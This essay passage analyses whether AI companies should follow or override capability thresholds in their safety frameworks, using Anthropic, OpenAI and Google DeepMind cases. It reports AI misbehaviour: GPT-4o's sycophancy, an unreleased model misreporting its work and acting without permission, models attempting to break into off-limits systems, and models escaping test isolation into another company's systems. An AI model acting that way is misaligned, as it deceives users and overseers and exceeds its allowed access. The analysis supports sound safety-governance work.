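Fast progress along a steady trend can be written into a rule. Suppose a company needs *L* months to build a safeguard and wants it ready before any model has a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If horizons double every *d* months, the company must start work when the best model reaches

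160 / 2^(*L*/*d*) hours.

If a safeguard takes six months to build and must be ready when models reach a horizon of 160 hours, work has to start at about 50 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 88 hours if they double every seven. Faster progress means starting at a shorter horizon, but the company can still write down that starting point well in advance. The rule fails if the trend changes. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 just as work began, models would reach 160 hours in three months and the safeguard would arrive three months late.

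Anthropic has used a rule of this kind. From October 2024, its policy called for a full reassessment whenever effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 roadmap goes further, suggesting that rules about dangerous releases may need a companion rule about the pace of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

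### Whether the trend has changed

The trend does seem to have changed at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's result that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. However, the estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

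Whether the change looks like a single jump depends partly on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. He thinks this explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and that the pace itself has increased.

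Forecasters have found the pace of AI progress hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Extending the old trend gave a little under 20. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she now thought her forecast much too low. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had solved nearly every task in METR's test. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, although the newer tasks make the comparison rough.

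A more basic objection is that nobody has a proper scale for judging whether progress is steady or sudden. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a unit that always means the same amount, as a degree does for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from 228 tasks and 26 models, where tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

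This objection undermines claims about jumps as much as claims about trends. It matters less for thresholds, which only require judging whether a model is above or below a certain level. A company needs a scale with equal steps to predict how soon a model will cross the threshold.

The trends also come mostly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such measures with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task horizon implied by METR's chart is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work. If both horizons grew at METR's current rate, a rule based on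 the chart would trigger about a year and a half before models could complete tasks of that length in practice.

Extending a trend does not help predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it recalled that language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote the first version in September 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and take many steps without supervision. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Still, the 2023 policy already had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, so Anthropic had foreseen some of what was coming.

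The argument for overriding a rule depends on changes that the people who wrote it could not have anticipated. Most of the documented change in AI has been rapid improvement at things people were already measuring, though this progress may well be faster than anything companies have had to write safety rules for.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind. Its if-then commitments tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

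The company soon found problems with its own rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It had also promised to test with enough margin to catch a dangerous model before a sixfold increase in effective compute, but its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. In October 2024 it concluded that self-copying models would not need level 3 safeguards, so it downgraded that threshold to a prompt for further tests. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

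The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed most often.

| Date | What Anthropic counted as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or can dramatically speed up scaling |
| February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
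| April 2026 | The same, with a note that AI's overall capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | The same, but not if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, progress at double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. The threshold is also crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

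Version 3.0, in February 2026, was the largest revision. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it stopped specifying safeguards more than one level ahead. It also turned protection against theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of these commitments, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals. It did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

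Anthropic's safety goals are not binding, but some are specific enough to check. For instance, the company aimed to be better by January 2027 at finding ways around its own biological weapons safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, though the company was judging its own work.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and the science of testing models was too immature to determine whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

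Only the first of these reasons, ambiguity, supports the claim that thresholds misfire. A company that fears falling behind may not want to act on a threshold even when it correctly identifies a dangerous model. Williams and Freund describe how this reluctance can also distort the measurement. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have brought heavy burdens or even a pause.

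Critics of the revision, including Williams and Freund, worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own rules. Some people lost trust in the company because they had thought the pause was a firm promise. But Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards under some conditions if competitors did not match them. On balance, they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a commitment it would not keep. They also think that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

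The current policy keeps a conditional form of the pause. Anthropic will delay development and release if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Most of Anthropic's revisions were not overrides, because they applied to every future model. But the company also rewrites the rules that bind it, sometimes just as they are about to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic found that its newest model had not crossed the lower research threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. Anthropic had just published the kind of report on sabotage risks that crossing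 the lower threshold would have required, so it had not ignored the threshold. But nobody outside the company could be sure whether it removed the threshold because the rule was bad or because following it would have been inconvenient.

### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, so a better model can hardly score higher. The *System Card* for Mythos Preview reports that the model saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete, objectively scored tests. The company had to rely more on trends in performance, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on the impressions of staff who had used the model, which it calls inherently subjective. It also admits finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

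Saturation does the most harm to tests that a company uses to rule out danger. A model that fails an easy biology test probably can't guide someone through making a weapon. One that passes might be able to, but the test can't confirm this because making a weapon also takes practical skills that it doesn't cover. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It has supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If time horizons keep growing at the pace METR currently measures, the newest models at the end of a seven-month trial would have almost four times the time horizon of the model tested.

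Even an exact number may not settle whether the research threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judged that the model's effect on research was in line with current trends. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who thought that it had.

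Anthropic then declared the threshold met on 10 November. According to the stock-market filing that Zinner quotes, it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, it had concluded, with stated uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz disputes that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

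When estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, a more carefully written rule cannot show whether the true figure is above 2, but it can specify what to do when nobody knows. Under the break-even condition, if failing to act on a real danger is nine times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly, the company should add them once there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic's 2024 policy had much the same effect, because it required the company to show that a model was safely below each threshold and to treat a doubtful model as if it had crossed. The company added the safeguards in several unclear cases. A threshold applied this way will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but ambiguity does not force anyone to decide case by case.

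Bad wording is a clearer kind of misfire. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams create new biological or chemical weapons. On a literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, because they make almost any scientific team more productive. Anthropic decided that the threshold was meant for a much larger effect, comparable to giving a team constant access to a world-leading expert, and that Mythos Preview fell short of it. In May 2026, the company rewrote the threshold to match this interpretation. The interpretation was probably the sensible one, but it let Anthropic set aside the plain words of its own rule when they applied.

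A threshold can also be missing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without a formal threshold. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and said its policy had not required this. This case is the best evidence that written rules can miss what matters most, but it does little to show that nobody could have written the right rule, since another company had already done so.

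### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" threshold for models that can automate the discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws, a description that fits Mythos Preview fairly well. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also has a level for cyberattacks.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
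|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acceleration of AI progress that crosses the top research threshold | Twofold | Fivefold, for several months | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Alternative test for that threshold | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | A superhuman AI research scientist | Models could replace any AI research team at similar cost |
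| Effect of competitors' behaviour | The strictest measures are recommendations to the industry | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

OpenAI also has a lower research threshold, for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. In November 2026 OpenAI added written safety arguments and a review at each step from research to staff use to release, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). All three companies thus combine written thresholds with arguments that people have to assess, and allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less.

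The frameworks also set different thresholds for the same danger. If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, Anthropic's threshold would be met and OpenAI's highest one would not, while Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. The danger of very fast progress does not depend on which company causes it, so at least one of these thresholds is probably set at the wrong level, but nobody has the data to tell which one.

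### Rules with no record of success

This lack of data is the main reason Meehl's evidence does not fully apply to capability thresholds. The case for the formulas in his comparisons rests on how well they predicted outcomes that researchers could count, but no one has counted catastrophes on either side of a capability threshold. We therefore can't calculate how often a threshold is right or set an upper limit on how often overriding it would help.

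A rule can be good without being fitted to data, as Wittman's schizophrenia scale showed. A capability threshold could be equally good, but nobody has been able to check. Its users also lose some of the consistency that rules normally provide, because two careful teams can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, as happened with the research threshold.

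A defender of thresholds can reply that people at AI companies probably share the weaknesses that lead others to make false exceptions. The probation officers' double counting and the bail judges' reaction to shocking cases did not depend on how good the rule was. A release committee could just as easily give extra weight to a test result that its threshold already includes, or become more cautious after an alarming incident with an unrelated model.

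The reply is right about people's habits but goes too far if it treats every departure from a threshold as a probable mistake. Researchers in the studies could tell false exceptions from real ones only because they knew the outcomes. If wrongly following a threshold and wrongly overriding it were equally harmful, even random overrides would help on average when the threshold was wrong more than half the time, although the company would do better to replace it. Overriding a weak threshold therefore does less harm on average, even if people are no better at choosing when to do it.

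The most encouraging precedent for overriding a rule comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could check a faulty risk score against the family's file. The closest equivalent for an AI release committee is what its own staff have seen the model do. Much of that evidence is now subjective, and the tests are saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum.

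## AI release decisions: whether developers can recognise real exceptions

An AI company's leaders are justified in overriding a threshold only if they can tell when it has given the wrong answer and their overrides do more good than harm. Researchers could test probation officers on both points because they had thousands of overrides and two years of arrest records to study. Only a few AI release decisions have been described publicly, mostly by the companies themselves.

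### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Before that, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a check it had never done before. Staff then found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. On a test built from real Firefox flaws, it produced a working attack in about 72% of attempts, while the company's previous best model did so in under 1%. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work.

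This was a cautious override, since Anthropic stated that its scaling policy did not require it. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and expected the risk from new biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Five days before the announcement, it had amended the policy to make clear that it might pause development or a release in cases the policy did not cover.

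The decision fits Meehl's four features fairly well. The central fact is objective, because an attack on a browser either works or fails and another team with the model can repeat the test. It takes no doubtful theory to believe that criminals would use such attacks. But the link between the model's skill and serious harm is far from certain. Attackers must still choose a target and get past its other defences, and defenders with the same model may repair the flaw first. The decision also involves interactions in Meehl's sense, because the effect of a release depends on who gets access and how quickly software makers respond.

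Mythos Preview is also not a typical broken-leg exception, because every later model with the same skill would raise the same problem. The problem therefore calls for a new rule, which Anthropic still had not written when it revised its policy in July.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released the next such model, Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the model's safeguards block answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and usually pass the request to a weaker model. At least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company now had more confidence in its safeguards, but conceded that they might block some harmless requests at first.

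Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market just over a week earlier, so commercial reasons may also have played a part. The timing fits either explanation. Anthropic kept a companion model, Mythos 5, for vetted partners, which supports its account.

Nobody can say how much harm the April decision prevented, just as a bank cannot know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. But the decision shows that staff can notice a dangerous ability that their written rules leave out, at least when they see the model use it.

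### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite a warning from its own staff. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed such updates. Each one went through automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to get a feel for it, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

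The automated tests of this update looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of the users' response.

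The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

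The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also counted such ratings. A model that had learned to please users was likely to score well on a measure of how pleased they were. The testers were judging something other than user approval, so they could catch an error that the training and the trial shared.

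Their warning was nevertheless very different from a broken leg. It was a feeling that nobody could confirm, and nobody knew how often such feelings came before real trouble. Anyone applying Meehl's test would have overruled the testers, just as they would overrule a gifted clinician whose reasons nobody else can check.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considered it OpenAI's biggest mistake to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' judgement. But he was writing after their warning had proved right. To judge the testers, we would also need to know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Then only 4 of their 23 warnings (17%) are correct. Delaying all 23 updates would still be worthwhile if launching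 a faulty update is more than 4.75 times as bad as delaying a sound one. Since a short delay does little harm and a faulty update can reach hundreds of millions of people, OpenAI might reasonably have acted on such warnings even if most were mistaken.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests and made problems such as deception and unreliability grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements looked good. The new tests make a past objection part of the rule, as the bank could do with its loan officer's flags, and the promise allows a cautious override based on testers' impressions.

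### Two versions of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the framework OpenAI had already written, a model is at this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

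OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed Astra for release. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to write attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

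The first version, GPT-6 Astra, came out two days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the limited first phase for businesses with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI had reached a similar decision by following a written threshold, without having to recognise an exception.

People still had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, which was the hardest judgment under the threshold. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to stop much of the rest. A company under pressure to release a model could too readily judge such a combination good enough, and it could do so without overriding the rule.

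OpenAI also tested whether the models would try to break into off-limits systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September) that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be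 unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model had fallen short of its safety standard, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

If the bar was a fixed standard, OpenAI was following a rule. After the GPT-4o episode, the company had made deception a possible reason to block a launch, and it treats alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend) as one of the safeguards that a model at the critical level needs. If the bar was an overall impression, the decision was closer to a cautious override. Jain's account that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations is consistent with both readings.

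Two poor results could also be bad luck. If OpenAI ran 40 alignment tests and each had a 5% chance of showing a false decline, it should expect two false declines. If it ran five, the chance of two or more would be only about 2%. Both declines were in behaviour that matters a great deal when a model works unsupervised, so a company might want to hold the model back even without statistical certainty.

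### Permission to relax when a rival does

These decisions all held a model back, but companies have also reserved the right to loosen their requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

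The clause still appears to be in force. In September 2026 OpenAI linked to the 2025 text as its current framework, although it had said in August that it would revise that text. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-6 Astra by pointing to the model's own safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

The case for such a clause is that a company's caution may achieve nothing if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model can already write a certain kind of attack, blocking requests for it mostly inconveniences honest customers. Adjusting the rule openly is also better than quietly reinterpreting it, because outsiders can see and criticise the change.

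Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025), which cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One danger is that small adjustments can add up. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 10%, considering that too little to matter, the total rises by 61%. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this, since a company that stays more protective than its rival cannot become the worst. But every company could still end up only slightly better than the worst.

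Anthropic has a similar provision with a different check. If the company argues that going ahead is acceptable partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public. The chief executive and the official in charge of the scaling policy normally approve its risk reports. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report, which at least requires approval from people who do not run the company day to day.

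The table shows how the main cases score on Meehl's features. For the first three cases, the relevant link is between the fact and serious harm. For the last, it is between a rival's release and the claim that relaxing safeguards would add little risk.

| Case | Direction | Objective fact? | Near-certain link? | Free of interactions? | Free of doubtful theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld | Cautious override | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
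| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | Cautious override, rejected | No | Unknown | Unknown | No theory given |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Rule apparently followed | Mostly | No | No | Mostly |
| Safeguards relaxed after a rival's release | Permissive override, allowed in advance | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these cases is as clear an exception as a broken leg. Anthropic's override is the best supported, but nobody can measure its benefit. The GPT-4o warning scores worst of the cautious cases, yet it is the only one that events have proved right.

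### How well experts have foreseen AI capabilities

A decision to override a threshold often includes a forecast of what people will be able to do with a model. Experts' forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions, when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

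In the same institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These are only two milestones, and people tend to remember the most dramatic forecasting failures. Still, they are evidence against permissive overrides in particular. A manager who wants to release a model that a threshold would stop will often argue that it could not help anyone do serious harm, but experts in the relevant science have badly underestimated what models can do.

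Recognising an ability that a model already has should be easier than predicting one years ahead. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that Astra was at the critical level, and tests confirmed it within four weeks. Anthropic's staff could see that Mythos Preview could break into browsers without having to forecast anything. But predicting the harm that will follow is much harder. The survey's median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, including the one on the virology test. Even if 1.5% were correct, more than 98 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, so nobody could tell from a few quiet years whether the experts were right.

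The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. If so, releasing a model with good safeguards and screening DNA orders would provide most of the benefit of withholding it, though no AI company controls whether the orders are screened.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Cautious overrides can do more good than harm even if the people making them are usually wrong. A company can release a wrongly withheld model later, as Anthropic did with a Mythos-class model after nine weeks. It can also restore an old version of a chatbot within a day, but it cannot take back a weapon design or files a criminal has stolen. If a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, a 1% chance of danger justifies holding a model back, and the company should be more than 99% sure a model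 is safe before overriding a threshold to release it.

Delay has drawbacks, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer one for its largest planned run, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

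Keeping a model from defenders does the most harm when they are short of time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage before powerful hacking tools become widely available. GPT-6 Astra appeared just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If defenders have about five months before another developer has a comparable model, a one-month delay in giving them access uses up a fifth of that time. But a company can give the model to defenders without giving it to everyone, as Anthropic did, so the argument is stronger against complete secrecy than against a restricted release.

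A broader objection is the one Anthropic raised against pausing alone, that less careful developers would take the lead and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true of a long halt in development, but it is a less convincing reason not to delay one release for a few weeks. A company that wants to release a model also has an obvious motive to believe the objection.

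Developers can also be too cautious. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released smaller versions in stages and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no written threshold to override, but its fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. The staged release limited the delay to about nine months and gave OpenAI some evidence for changing its mind.

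Commercial pressure, by contrast, favours release. Suppose a dangerous release would cause harm worth 1,000, of which the company would bear 50 in lawsuits and lost customers. A needless delay costs 10, all of it borne by the company. For society, the harm is 100 times the cost of delay, so the company should hold the model back if the chance of danger is above about 1%. The company's share of the harm is only 5 times the cost of delay, so it would gain from holding the model back only if the chance were above about 17%. A company that correctly put the chance at 10% would still gain, on average, by releasing the model.

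The managers who make the final decision are also responsible for the business. Commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome, since OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while competing hard with Anthropic. But we cannot infer from two cautious decisions at two companies how often commercial motives decide closer cases, which the public may never hear about.

Release decisions also give people little chance to learn. Suppose a company makes eight releases and none leads to a catastrophe. If each release carried the same risk, that risk could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The company would need 299 releases without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below 1%. By then its models would be too different from the first ones to be counted together.

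Smaller failures are more informative because they happen more often. During tests of hacking skills in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built new tests based on the incident to check whether its safeguards for released models would have prevented it, and believes they would have. Companies could also record each override with a prediction that they can check within months, such as how many serious flaws the partners will find. Anthropic's policy already requires something similar for certain models that it starts using internally between its regular risk reports. The next report must review whether the decision still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since.

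### Allowing overrides only toward caution

Because mistakenly releasing a model can do more harm than mistakenly holding it back, one proposal is to let a company's staff hold back a model that the threshold allows, but never release one that the threshold stops. The company would then release a model only if it passed both the rule and the staff's review.

Suppose a threshold allows 84 models, of which 4 are dangerous, and stops 16, of which 6 are dangerous. Reviewers recognise half of the dangerous models and wrongly suspect one in ten of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens if they can override the threshold in each direction, where *k* is the harm of a dangerous release divided by the harm of a needless delay.

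| Permitted override | Models overridden | Rule was wrong | Rule was right | Improves decisions if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 2 | 8 | *k* is above 4 |
| Permissive | 12 | 9 | 3 | *k* is below 3 |

The permissive overrides are right 75% of the time and the cautious ones only 20%. But if a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the cautious overrides do much more good than harm, and the permissive ones do much more harm than good. A company that judged its reviewers by the percentage of correct overrides would therefore let them make permissive overrides but not cautious ones, when it should do the opposite.

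Under commercial pressure, staff are more likely to find reasons to call a dangerous-looking model safe than to find dangers in one that looks safe. The proposal also reduces their incentive to look for such reasons, because no argument can get a model past a threshold.

Allowing only cautious overrides does not make reviewers better at recognising exceptions, though it does determine which kind of mistake they will make. Nearly all of the federal probation officers' overrides were cautious, so in practice they already worked under something like this proposal, and the predictions got worse. If reviewers hold back AI models almost at random, they will delay releases and add little safety. If the main reason for holding models back is that a catastrophe would be so harmful, a stricter threshold for every model would be more consistent, as it would be for the bank.

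However, a stricter threshold cannot deal with a danger that nobody has thought to include, so reviewers can add the most in those cases. It would be reasonable to let them withhold a model over such a danger for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, and then require the company to add the danger to the rule or release the model. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have had to write a threshold for cyberattacks soon after it withheld Mythos Preview. The reviewers would have to be honest about new evidence, because otherwise they could hold a model back indefinitely by naming a new danger every two months.

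A ban on permissive overrides can do harm when the threshold is badly written. If Anthropic could never have departed from the literal wording of its earlier threshold for new biological weapons, it would have had to stop releasing many ordinary models until it rewrote the threshold. That delay may be acceptable, because it forces the company to correct the wording openly, but only if the company can do so quickly.

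In some cases it is unclear which choice is the cautious one. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing that it would not release the model to the public. Withholding a model from the public protects against criminals who might misuse it, but not against the risk that the model will damage systems inside the company or help build a more dangerous successor. To reduce those risks, a cautious override would have to restrict the company's own use of the model or pause its training, as OpenAI did in August. A policy that allows overrides only toward caution must therefore specify which risk the override should reduce.

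The most serious weakness is that a company can rewrite or remove its threshold instead of overriding it. A ban on permissive overrides would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its lower research threshold in February 2026. A company could partly fix this by applying a looser threshold only to models it starts training after the change, which would stop it from relaxing the rule for a model awaiting release. It could make an exception for urgent corrections to a badly worded threshold, if people outside management approved them. But the company could repeal these restrictions too, unless a regulator or another outside body has the power to enforce them.
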